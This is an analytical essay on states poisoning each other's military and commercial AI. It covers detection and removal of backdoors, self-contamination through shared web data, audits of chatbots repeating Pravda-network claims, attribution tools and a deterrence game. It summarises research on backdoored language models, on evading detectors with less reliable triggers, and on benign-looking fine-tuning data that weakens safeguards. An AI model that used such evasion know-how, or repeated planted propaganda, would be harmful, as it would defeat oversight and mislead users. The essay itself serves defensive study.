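Results on other data vary widely. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned collections of images and text. Three older filters caught on average 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 percent of the poison, while the new one always caught at least 90 percent. It also threw away up to 16.2 percent of the clean data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most of the filter settings they tried found none of the poison.

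The best result comes from *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for fine-tuning data that caught every poisoned example in all 16 settings tested and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. So a defender who holds the complete dataset can sometimes stop an attack completely. However, researchers usually test new filters against existing attacks, and a state's specialists would design their poison to evade the filter.

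#### Checking a finished model

State B often has no training data to inspect, because it bought the model or downloaded it. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to work on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes more computing power but was arguably more successful.

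One method related to trigger inversion can search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. A language model that has learned a fixed malicious reply tends to complete that reply once it has the first word. The detector therefore tries each word in the model's vocabulary as an opening and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

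In TrojAI's language-model tests, several detectors achieved a perfect score of 1.00, but the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When they tried four of the perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker may therefore be able to make a backdoor harder to detect by making it less reliable. This does not always work, since in a similar test on question-answering models the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

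The perfect scores also came from models with about 7 billion parameters and fixed trigger phrases. Reese and colleagues say the programme did not cover larger models, advanced reasoning models or agents, and they describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem. A government that relied on the perfect scores alone would greatly overestimate its own safety.

The programme also found many weaknesses that nobody had planted, similar to the earlier example of a classifier that wrongly associates a certain stripe with lorries. These "natural Trojans" caused detectors to flag clean models throughout the programme. State B would want to repair such a flaw whatever its origin, but it would be a mistake to retaliate for one that nobody planted.

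#### Removing the poison

Once State B has found a backdoor, it may want to know which data caused it. Suppose its photographs came from 16 suppliers, and only one supplied poison. Engineers could retrain the classifier without half of the suppliers, check whether the fault disappeared, and then repeat the test on the half that contains the poisoner. Four rounds would identify the supplier. Graf and colleagues took about nine hours to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on four powerful servers, so four rounds on a model that small would take a day and a half. A leading language model would take far more time and money.

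This search works only if State B knows the trigger, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the fault is gone. The search also requires good records of where each photograph came from. Finding the supplier does not establish who poisoned the data, because the supplier may also have been a victim.

State B could instead try to clean the model it has. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet do this with certainty, because some weakness may remain after the repair. Repairs can also ruin the model. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), one defence cut a backdoor's success rate in an image-and-text model to 0.37 percent but left the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs at 15 to 20 percent.

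Retraining from scratch on data that State B trusts is the safest remedy and usually the most expensive. A cheaper alternative is distillation, in which engineers train a new model on the old model's answers to clean inputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that distillation reduced the success rate of ordinary backdoors in image classifiers from near-perfect to almost zero. One kind of backdoor still worked more than 96 percent of the time because it relied on features that clean images also contain. Distillation would therefore probably remove a backdoor triggered by a painted mark that appears on no ordinary vehicle, but it might not remove one triggered by a common type of camouflage net.

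All this work costs far more than $60, but a direct comparison would be unfair. The $60 pays for altered pictures in a public collection, with no assurance that any military system will use them. The defender's spending also pays for finding ordinary faults, which State B would have to do even if it had no enemies.

### Why military systems are harder to poison

Most of the cheap attacks begin on the open web, and material planted there may never reach a classifier trained on a closed network. Gaining access to the training data is therefore probably the largest cost of the attack, and none of these experiments measured it.

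The same experiments show why access is so valuable to an attacker. Someone who labels photographs for State B could plausibly alter 90 of them in an afternoon. Closed datasets are also much smaller than the web, and State B can check them more thoroughly, as GradSentry's success suggests. But a closed network does not remove poison already hidden in a commercial language model that the military fine-tunes.

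The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is sceptical that laboratory results show what would happen in war. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that in most demonstrations the researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The agency started a 24-month programme called SABER to test attacks on military ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* programme page says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown." The lack of operational evidence is a reason to doubt the most alarming claims about poisoning, but it doesn't assure a commander that a particular system is safe.

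SABER appears to have published no detection rates, but its contracts give some idea of what it costs to measure them. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports another worth $3.9 million. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, one nine-month stage includes four exercises with unmanned ground vehicles. These sums are small for a defence ministry, but they cover only a few types of machine.

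#### An attack that the attacker cannot test

A researcher can poison a model, measure the result and try again, but State A cannot run State B's classifier to see whether its backdoor works. State A could build an imitation to practise on, but it would have to guess what other data State B uses, how State B trains the model and whether State B has replaced it since.

Even with identical preparation, results vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model at the standard rate three times, changing only the random settings. With the rare trigger, the largest model averaged 10.5 percent, but one run reached 20.0 percent, so the other two must have averaged about 6 percent. State A would get one run, chosen by State B. It would not learn the result until it needed the backdoor in a war, when a failure could lose it the launchers the backdoor was supposed to hide.

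State B may also destroy the backdoor without noticing it. Armies retrain their classifiers as new vehicles and terrain appear, and further clean training weakened some of the backdoors described above while leaving others almost intact. This is a serious drawback for pre-positioning, because the longer State A waits, the less it can rely on the backdoor. State A could keep adding poison, but each addition would give State B another chance to catch the person responsible.

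#### Other sensors and human checks

State B's drone may carry a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one. A painted mark that causes a classifier to label a launcher a "civilian truck" in a photograph may be invisible in a heat image. Suppose the backdoor fools the photographic classifier 90 percent of the time, and a separate thermal classifier misses the launcher 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail only 18 percent of the time. In most of the remaining cases the two classifiers disagree, and that gives State B a reason to look for the fault.

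Independence is difficult to guarantee. If the same contractor labelled the photographs and the heat images, one dishonest employee could corrupt both. Engineers might also feed both cameras into a single model, which could learn to rely on the one with poisoned training data. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the programme's attackers to consider several sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The agency also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about their targets. Results from those tests would be much better evidence about war than another experiment on public images.

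State B can check what a language model does, though it has no second camera to compare the model against. Hu and colleagues recommend examining an agent's commands before it carries them out, restricting what it may do and requiring a person to approve dangerous steps. These controls work even if nobody finds the poison. They help less when the model produces a plausible but false assessment of the enemy, because there is no single forbidden action to detect.

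### Why attacking a rival protects nothing at home

Poisoning a rival's AI usually does not reduce the rival's ability to poison in return. If State A bombs State B's airfield, State B has fewer aircraft with which to bomb State A. But if State A corrupts State B's vehicle classifier, State B's intelligence service can still corrupt State A's, because it does not need its own classifier to do so. The exception would be an attack on AI that State B uses to prepare its own poison, but State B could still write false reports or change labels without AI.

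Cheap poisoning therefore leaves both sides exposed, and the side with the better attackers is no safer for having them. State A's expected loss from poisoning is roughly:

expected loss = P(rival poisons) × P(poison works) × damage

Defence reduces the second term, and good backup systems reduce the third. Offence can affect only the first term. It may raise it, or lower it if fear of retaliation restrains the rival.

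In the earlier hypothetical, State B had a 60 percent chance of trying to poison State A's data if State A held back and a 70 percent chance if State A attacked. Suppose half of State B's attempts succeed and each success costs State A $100 million. State A then expects to lose $30 million if it holds back and $35 million if it attacks. A defence that halves State B's success rate saves State A $15 million if it holds back and $17.5 million if it attacks. State A should therefore want the defence in either case, but more so if it intends to strike first.

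This calculation leaves out whatever State A gains by harming State B. If that gain is worth more than the extra $5 million in expected losses, State A may still attack. With the defence in place, the extra loss falls to $2.5 million, so a well-protected state has less reason to hold back. Conti's plan to build offence and defence together could therefore make the United States more likely to poison a rival's data.

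The case for spending more on defence depends on how much protection the extra money buys. Improta's results are discouraging, and a state could spend heavily on filters that catch little. But it can start with measures that don't require recognising poisoned data, such as keeping records of where data came from, training a second sensor separately and limiting what an agent may do. Much of this spending is useful even if the rival never attacks. Reese and colleagues found that some of TrojAI's methods also help to find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

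Spending more on offence probably brings diminishing returns. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, another 250 add little, so the extra money has to go on recruiting insiders and penetrating closed networks, which is slow and risky. A state that already has good spies might still find this worthwhile, but its spies would not stop a rival from using the same methods against it.

Governments may have started with little protection. In 2019 Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, estimated that less than one percent of spending on AI addressed its security weaknesses (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). That estimate is old, and TrojAI and SABER have since added to the effort. If spending is still near that level, the cheapest improvements in defence are probably still available, and a state that depends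 heavily on AI would do well to buy them before it considers poisoning another state's AI.

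## When both sides learn from the same data

If State A poisons a public data source to corrupt State B's AI, it could harm itself even if no one detects the attack. State A's own developers may collect the poisoned data, and so may its allies and the companies that supply its ports and hospitals. State A cannot prevent this by threatening retaliation, because the poisoned data is its own.

### How a false page could come home

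Suppose both armies use the same type of missile launcher, and State A's intelligence service publishes a web page that describes it as a mobile crane. The service hopes that a language model used by State B's analysts will learn the claim.

A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, must first find the page and read its text. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pages each month. Some propaganda fails at this stage. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media. Several Glassbridge pages reached the archive without their articles because the crawler did not run the code that displays the text.

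Other organisations then filter the archive to make training datasets. According to Graf and colleagues, two public datasets, DCLM and FineWeb, take all their documents from Common Crawl, and a third, Dolma 3, takes 97 percent. A page that passes the filters may therefore end up in several datasets, and more than once in each. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, but only 58 million after removing repeats.

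Next, a company in State B trains a model on one of these datasets. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The claim about the crane could survive in wording that State A's own filters would not recognise.

If the company releases its model with open weights, developers in other countries can build on it. *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Staheli, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes Chinese companies building on each other's models and on American ones, so a single flaw can cross borders unnoticed. A contractor in State A might fine-tune one of these models to sort intelligence reports, and the model would then describe State B's launchers as cranes. A port authority might use another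 to screen cargo and clear a launcher as construction equipment.

People can spread the error too. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems now rely on the same reference works, such as Wikipedia. An analyst in State A who doubted the model's answer might look it up, find the same false claim and take it as confirmation.

Most false pages would fail at one of these steps, but a large country has many AI systems. If each of 200 systems in State A had a 1 percent chance of picking up the claim, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. In practice, many systems share a dataset or a base model, so their chances are not independent. This makes it less likely that at least one system picks up the claim, but more likely that many pick it up together.

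State A probably could not protect its own developers just by blocking the web addresses it used. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, where a list of official addresses would miss them.

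Each of these studies covers one stage of the process by which a state's poisoned data could end up in its own military systems. None traces the whole process, so self-contamination remains a plausible risk without a documented military case.

### Which countries depend most on shared data

A state that relies less on a public data source can poison it at less risk to itself. Suppose poisoning a source would do $100 million of damage to a country that trained all its AI on it, and proportionately less to a country that used it less. If State A trains 80 percent of its AI on the source and State B trains 20 percent, poisoning it costs State A $80 million and State B $20 million, whoever does it. State B might accept a $20 million loss to do that damage to State A, but State A would be foolish to poison the source.

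The United States looks more like State A. Staheli describes a "data monoculture" in which many leading American developers draw on the same few web collections, so one poisoning campaign could affect several supposedly independent models. American companies also use foreign open-weight models. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the same commission that the United States had lost its lead in open models to China. He said that even major American companies run Chinese models, because they can do so on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an American AI company.

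According to Staheli, China's leading developers control more of their own data collection and can draw on records the state gathers. China also blocks American AI services, and Lohn thinks the government may fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. But Chinese developers still build on American open models, and American companies accuse them of training on answers from closed ones. Chinese companies, universities and agencies also pool data, so an insider who corrupted one shared dataset could reach many users at once.

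It is harder to tell whether Russia trains on the same data as its rivals. Li and colleagues found that state media supplies 1.0 percent of Russian-language web pages, compared with 0.2 percent of Chinese-language ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, notes that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so even Russian text from outside state media tends to give only the official position on some subjects. Russian developers also reuse foreign models. The Saiga family of Russian-language models, for example, is fine-tuned from foreign open-weight ones. None of this shows what the Russian armed forces train on.

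Wikipedia is a small part of the text that models learn from, at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. In the Chinese-language dataset that Waight and colleagues searched, documents matching state text outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. But developers can give Wikipedia extra weight, and search tools and people consult it constantly, so its share of documents understates its influence.

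#### Are open societies more exposed?

Conti and others assume that open, technologically advanced countries have more to lose from poisoning. Trends in the English-language web give this some support. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39 percent of English-language state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. When a free press withholds its articles from AI developers, a larger share of the news those developers can collect comes from government-controlled outlets.

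The 93 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America, the US government's own broadcaster, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share reached 82 percent. More importantly, the English-language web is so large that state media of every kind made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025.

Smaller languages have less protection. State media supplies 17.8 percent of web pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, but also 7.7 percent in Norwegian Nynorsk, where the source is an independent public broadcaster. The Belarusian and Nynorsk shares are nearly equal even though Norway is a far more open society than Belarus, so the size of the language seems to matter more than the political system. Graf and colleagues likewise expect poisoners to saturate a language more easily when it has little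 text online.

Open societies may also discover poisoned data sooner, because outside researchers can inspect public datasets and publish what they find. A closed state that keeps foreigners away from its data also keeps away people who might notice that something is wrong.

The common claim that open countries are more exposed to data poisoning than closed ones is about half right. American chatbots and office tools are probably more exposed to poisoned public text than systems built on closed Chinese data. The claim is much weaker for an American vehicle classifier trained on the military's own photographs. It also doesn't account for the finished models a closed country may import.

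### What the Pravda network has achieved

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-documented state-linked attempt to influence AI in this way. The Decoder reported that it had 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people are not the main audience. DFRLab says the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape language models' answers, but it infers this from the network's behaviour.

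#### Effects on live search

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputed that result. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. All 34 of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Questions about well-known falsehoods, which reputable outlets had already debunked, produced none.

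The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are subjects that good sources hardly cover. When a chatbot with a search tool looks up one of these subjects, it finds only Pravda's pages and uses them. On this view, the problem is a shortage of reliable information rather than Russia having "groomed" the models to repeat its account.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but the network can still do harm. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, since no honest reporter will have covered it. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russia had falsely claimed to control. When researchers asked whether Russia had taken the town, the French model Mistral Large answered yes without caveat. When they repeated the question, it sometimes replied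 that there was no evidence for the claim.

GDI deliberately chose subjects of this kind. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them. They often repeated a claim without endorsing it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of its 128 answers, and Claude in about a fifth.

Other recent audits found lower rates. In July 2026, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) ("Study") described a report by Demos, a British think tank, on claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52 percent directly refuted them. The largest audit appeared in December. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine and collected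 nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even on questions drawn from propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative.

These results differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what ordinary users see, while GDI's is closer to the worst case. If one in a thousand of an ordinary user's questions fell into a data void, about 0.07 percent of the answers would contain a Kremlin claim at GDI's rate. For an intelligence analyst who asks about obscure villages and military units, half of all questions might fall into data voids, and 35 percent of the answers would contain a Kremlin claim.

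That analyst could be Russian. An officer in Moscow who asked a foreign company's chatbot whether Russia held Volnoye might be given the Russian defence ministry's own false claim. Russian material has also reached a chatbot from China, one of Russia's closest partners. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* reports on a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, that asked chatbots 300 questions about the war. China's DeepSeek, like its American competitors, often cited sources linked to the Russian state.

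A developer can reduce these effects without retraining the model by blocking the sites. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in its search results for only one of 34 matched answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, perhaps because other sites had repeated it, but the sample was too small to be sure.

#### Effects on training

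It is hard to tell from the audits whether Pravda has changed what models learn, because a chatbot can repeat a page it has just looked up. Common Crawl provides more direct evidence, since DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Pravda's material could also reach training data through Wikipedia, where contributors have cited its sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

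The 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment are a poor guide to the effect of the 40,000 pages. Those documents trained a model to react to a phrase that appeared nowhere else in its data. Pravda's articles are about a heavily reported war, so a model also trains on many other accounts that can counteract their claims.

A model also does not learn everything in the archive. DFRLab gave a large version of Llama 3.1 the openings of articles and checked whether it could continue with the original words. The model reproduced almost all of an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not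 properly test Pravda because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

### What state media does to a model

Waight and colleagues have the strongest evidence that government text can change a model during training. They matched 3.1 million documents in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public dataset, to articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, but the share reached nearly 24 percent among those that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

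This is consistent with Li and colleagues' much lower figure of 0.2 percent for Chinese, because they counted only pages on state outlets' websites. If 12 percent of Waight and colleagues' matches came from official or news sites, those sites supplied about 0.2 percent of their dataset. The two teams used different datasets, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting only official websites misses most of a government's influence.

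To test what such text does, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese text. They trained one version on news that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then used standard training in English to turn each version into an assistant. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of cases. The other two sets of text had weaker effects.

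The effect survived the later training, whereas a planted preference mostly faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models, possibly because the later training was in English and did little to change the model's behaviour in Chinese. The effect is probably weaker in practice, however, because the model had previously been trained on little Chinese text and was then trained on thousands of similar articles together.

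Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 percent of the time, but saw no difference on questions about other subjects. Part of this may come from text written by ordinary Chinese people, which may also be more favourable to China than English text is. Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on 2026 models and found that the pattern held and newer models had memorised considerably more state text.

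Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional, in which case it is not data poisoning. A government could still exploit the influence deliberately, but could also be misled by it. If Chinese officials ask a model how well their institutions work, the model may repeat their own publicity as if it were analysis.

### Can the attacker confine the damage?

State A might try to limit self-contamination by writing its poison in State B's language, but this would only partly protect it. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the scripted Chinese articles had the strongest effect in Chinese. The effect also spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters or fragments with Chinese, and to English.

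The language barrier also gives the least protection to American systems that study China, because they are the most likely to read Chinese. Poison in Chinese would therefore threaten the analysts who most need accurate information about the country. A model's nationality doesn't predict how it will respond, either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested several open-weight models on Russian disinformation. When they asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukraine resisted the disinformation least, and one adapted for Russia rejected it most strongly.

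Live search weakens the barrier further. Li and colleagues gave four models 720 questions about disputed territories and let them consult state media. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country's outlets they consulted, and English-language articles had the strongest effect. State A could not expect poisoned English text to affect only English-speaking users, because a model may look up an English page to answer a question in Arabic.

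Poisoned data about one subject may also affect a model's answers on others. Waight and colleagues found that several commercial models answered questions about Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English, but they found no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. This is weak evidence that a bias about one country spreads to another, because Chinese media may simply praise China's friends. Lohn cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China's DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when users said they were working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Somebody may have intended this, or the model may have learned a political association that carried over into the unrelated task of coding.

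A trigger offers much better control, but the one that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiment was ordinary text, which State A's own computers may well contain too. A rare trigger would be safer for State A but less effective.

A trigger also protects State A only while it stays secret. Suppose a contractor has trained the classifier in State A's drones on the marked photographs. If State B captures a marked launcher and works out what the mark does, it can paint the mark on its own launchers, and State A's drones will fail to detect them. The United States faced a similar danger in Vietnam, where its own troops might have picked up the ammunition it had sabotaged.

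An attacker can confine the damage most reliably by avoiding shared data. An insider who alters photographs on State B's closed network creates little danger for State A, unless State B later sells the classifier or shares the photographs. Recruiting an insider is slow and risky, though. If a state instead leaves false material in public, it exposes itself, its allies and its civilian companies to it.

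## Whether the victim can tell, and when the threat of retaliation works

Unlike self-contamination, retaliation depends on the victim noticing a fault in its AI, recognising it as an attack and identifying the state responsible. If, to use invented figures, State B notices 60 percent of attacks, recognises half of those as attacks and then names the right state half the time, it will identify the attacker in only 15 percent of cases. Even a small chance of retaliation can still deter State A if the retaliation would do enough damage.

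### Noticing a fault, recognising an attack and naming the attacker

State B would see little sign of the backdoor in its vehicle classifier. When the backdoor works, a drone flies past a marked launcher without identifying it. State B would discover the error only if someone reviewed the footage or the launcher later fired.

Delay makes the investigation harder. State A might plant its photographs in the first year, State B might train on them in the second, and the marked launchers might not appear until the fifth. By then the contractor who supplied the photographs may have gone out of business, and State B may have replaced the classifier and thrown away its records.

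An attacker may also delete the poisoned data, leaving investigators with only the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and tried four ways of finding the triggers without the training data. Three methods adjusted an input step by step until the model misbehaved, but never found the planted trigger. The fourth tried candidate words one at a time and succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, and State B's investigators would not have that help.

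Even an obvious fault may have an innocent cause, such as data drift, careless labelling or a weakness that nobody planted. Sabotage can also look like an innocent fault. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that while Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic saboteurs.

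Damage to a language model is especially hard to interpret because harmless-looking data can cause it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary examples, many of them lists and maths questions. They chose examples that pushed the model in the same direction as harmful ones would. Attempts to get past the model's safeguards then succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random examples. An investigator could correctly trace such a fault to particular examples and still wrongly conclude that an enemy had planted them.

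Naming the attacker usually takes evidence from outside the data. A mislabelled photograph does not show who changed the label, so State B might need an intercepted order, a payment record or a defector. It might be unable to publish that evidence without exposing an agent. Attackers also imitate one another. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, as Baliga and colleagues recount.

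### Tracing poisoned data to its source

Computer scientists have made progress on the narrower problem of finding the training examples that caused a known error. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presented the first accurate tool for this. State B would give the tool the classifier, all the training data and one photograph of a launcher that the classifier had labelled "civilian truck".

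The tool first groups the training examples by how each one would change the model's parameters. It then makes the model forget one group and checks whether the error is still there. If it is, the tool concludes that the group didn't cause the error, sets it aside and divides up the rest. In one test, the model's resistance to the wrong label was 0.09, on a scale where zero means complete acceptance. Forgetting an unpoisoned group lowered it to 0.02, while forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

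In the main tests, on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples. When attackers tried to disguise their poison, their attacks mostly stopped working before the disguise could defeat the tool. Still, up to 16 of every 1,000 flagged examples could be clean, and a hasty investigator might accuse an honest supplier.

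The tool can also help distinguish poisoning from other errors. If forgetting either of the first two groups changes the error, the tool rules out any particular set of examples as the cause. It was right about all of the roughly 2,500 errors that came from disguised inputs or from ordinary mistakes on test data. Those tests did not cover a batch of photographs that a worker had mislabelled by accident. Such a batch would probably look just like sabotage, because the tool finds the examples responsible but cannot show why someone created them.

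Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could stage an error so that the tracing tool blames an innocent data provider. They want tamper-resistant records of where data came from, and a person to confirm any accusation. They also argue that tracing can deter attackers, who have to evade it every time. This argument is more convincing for criminals, whom a court can punish, than for an intelligence service that can deny responsibility.

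#### Progress since 2022

Tracing now works very well for systems that look up documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, planted five false texts for each test question in databases of up to millions of documents. Their tool takes the documents most relevant to a question and measures how strongly each one pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the harmless texts it examined, missed less than 1 percent of the poisoned ones and took about two seconds per question. But the tool runs only after a user has reported a wrong answer, and an analyst who asks about an obscure enemy unit may have no way of knowing that the answer is wrong.

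Some organisations train a model jointly without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing an error in such a model to the participants who caused it. This comes closer to naming an attacker, although someone else may have broken into those participants' computers.

Progress on language models is less impressive. Reddy and colleagues can analyse all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight processors, so size is no longer the main obstacle for data of this kind. To test accuracy, they took two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code and checked whether their method ranked that code above similar secure code. Its AUC was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for the other, where guessing scores 0.5. A result as weak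 as the second would be a very poor basis for accusing a government of poisoning.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that estimates of a training example's influence may correspond only weakly to the effect of removing the example or giving it more weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A government looking for a pretext could do the same, and outsiders could hardly check its work if the training data were secret.

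An investigator who tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone may miss the poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question mentioned Michael. With the ordinary lists for contrast, the model probably learned to connect German with the name rather than with lists of numbers.

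The same pattern appeared in a small image classifier. The poison consisted of 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and the false label "7". When the training data included no clean versions of those digits, the classifier called other digits with the patch sevens 9.8 percent of the time. With 9,000 clean versions in the training data, the rate was 60.5 percent.

An investigator who tested the poisoned batch by itself might therefore declare it safe. The supplier search described earlier, in which engineers retrain without half of the data and see whether the fault disappears, could do worse by leading them to an honest supplier, because removing the clean digits would also remove most of the fault. Clarke and colleagues did not try such a search, but their results are a good reason not to rely on one.

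### A repeated game of restraint

Even unreliable detection can discourage attacks if two states expect to deal with each other for a long time. The following game illustrates this, but it is not an estimate of how real governments behave. It resembles a 1984 model of cartels by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut prices or demand is weak.

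In each period, either state can poison the other's data. An attack benefits the attacker by g and harms the victim by h. Because h is greater than g, each state loses h − g in any period when both attack. After each period, both states may see a public alarm, such as a news report that someone has found poisoned data. The probability of an alarm is p after an attack and q, the false-alarm rate, after a period with no attack.

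Both states hold back until the first alarm, whatever caused it, and then poison each other forever. The threat is credible because a state that stopped alone would give up g and still lose h. The discount factor d measures patience. If d is 0.9, a loss in the next period counts 90 percent as much as the same loss now.

Let W be the value to each state of permanent mutual poisoning. Adding up the discounted losses gives:

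W = −(h − g) / (1 − d)

Let V be the value of restraint before any alarm. A state that holds back gains nothing now. In the next period it faces mutual poisoning with probability q, and otherwise restraint continues:

V = d[qW + (1 − q)V]

A state that attacks once and then returns to restraint receives:

g + d[pW + (1 − p)V]

Restraint holds if V is at least as large as this. Rearranging the terms gives:

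g ≤ d(p − q)(V − W)

The left side is the immediate gain from attacking. The right side is the extra risk of an alarm, p − q, multiplied by what an alarm costs, V − W, and discounted because the cost comes later. Solving the first two equations gives V − W = (h − g) / (1 − d + dq), so the condition becomes:

g ≤ d(p − q)(h − g) / (1 − d + dq)

Now let g be 1, h be 3 and p be 0.3, the same chance State B had of noticing and recognising an attack in the example at the start of this section. State B does not need to identify the attacker here, because there is only one suspect.

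| Case | d | q | Gain from attacking | Expected cost of attacking | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 5.4 | Yes |
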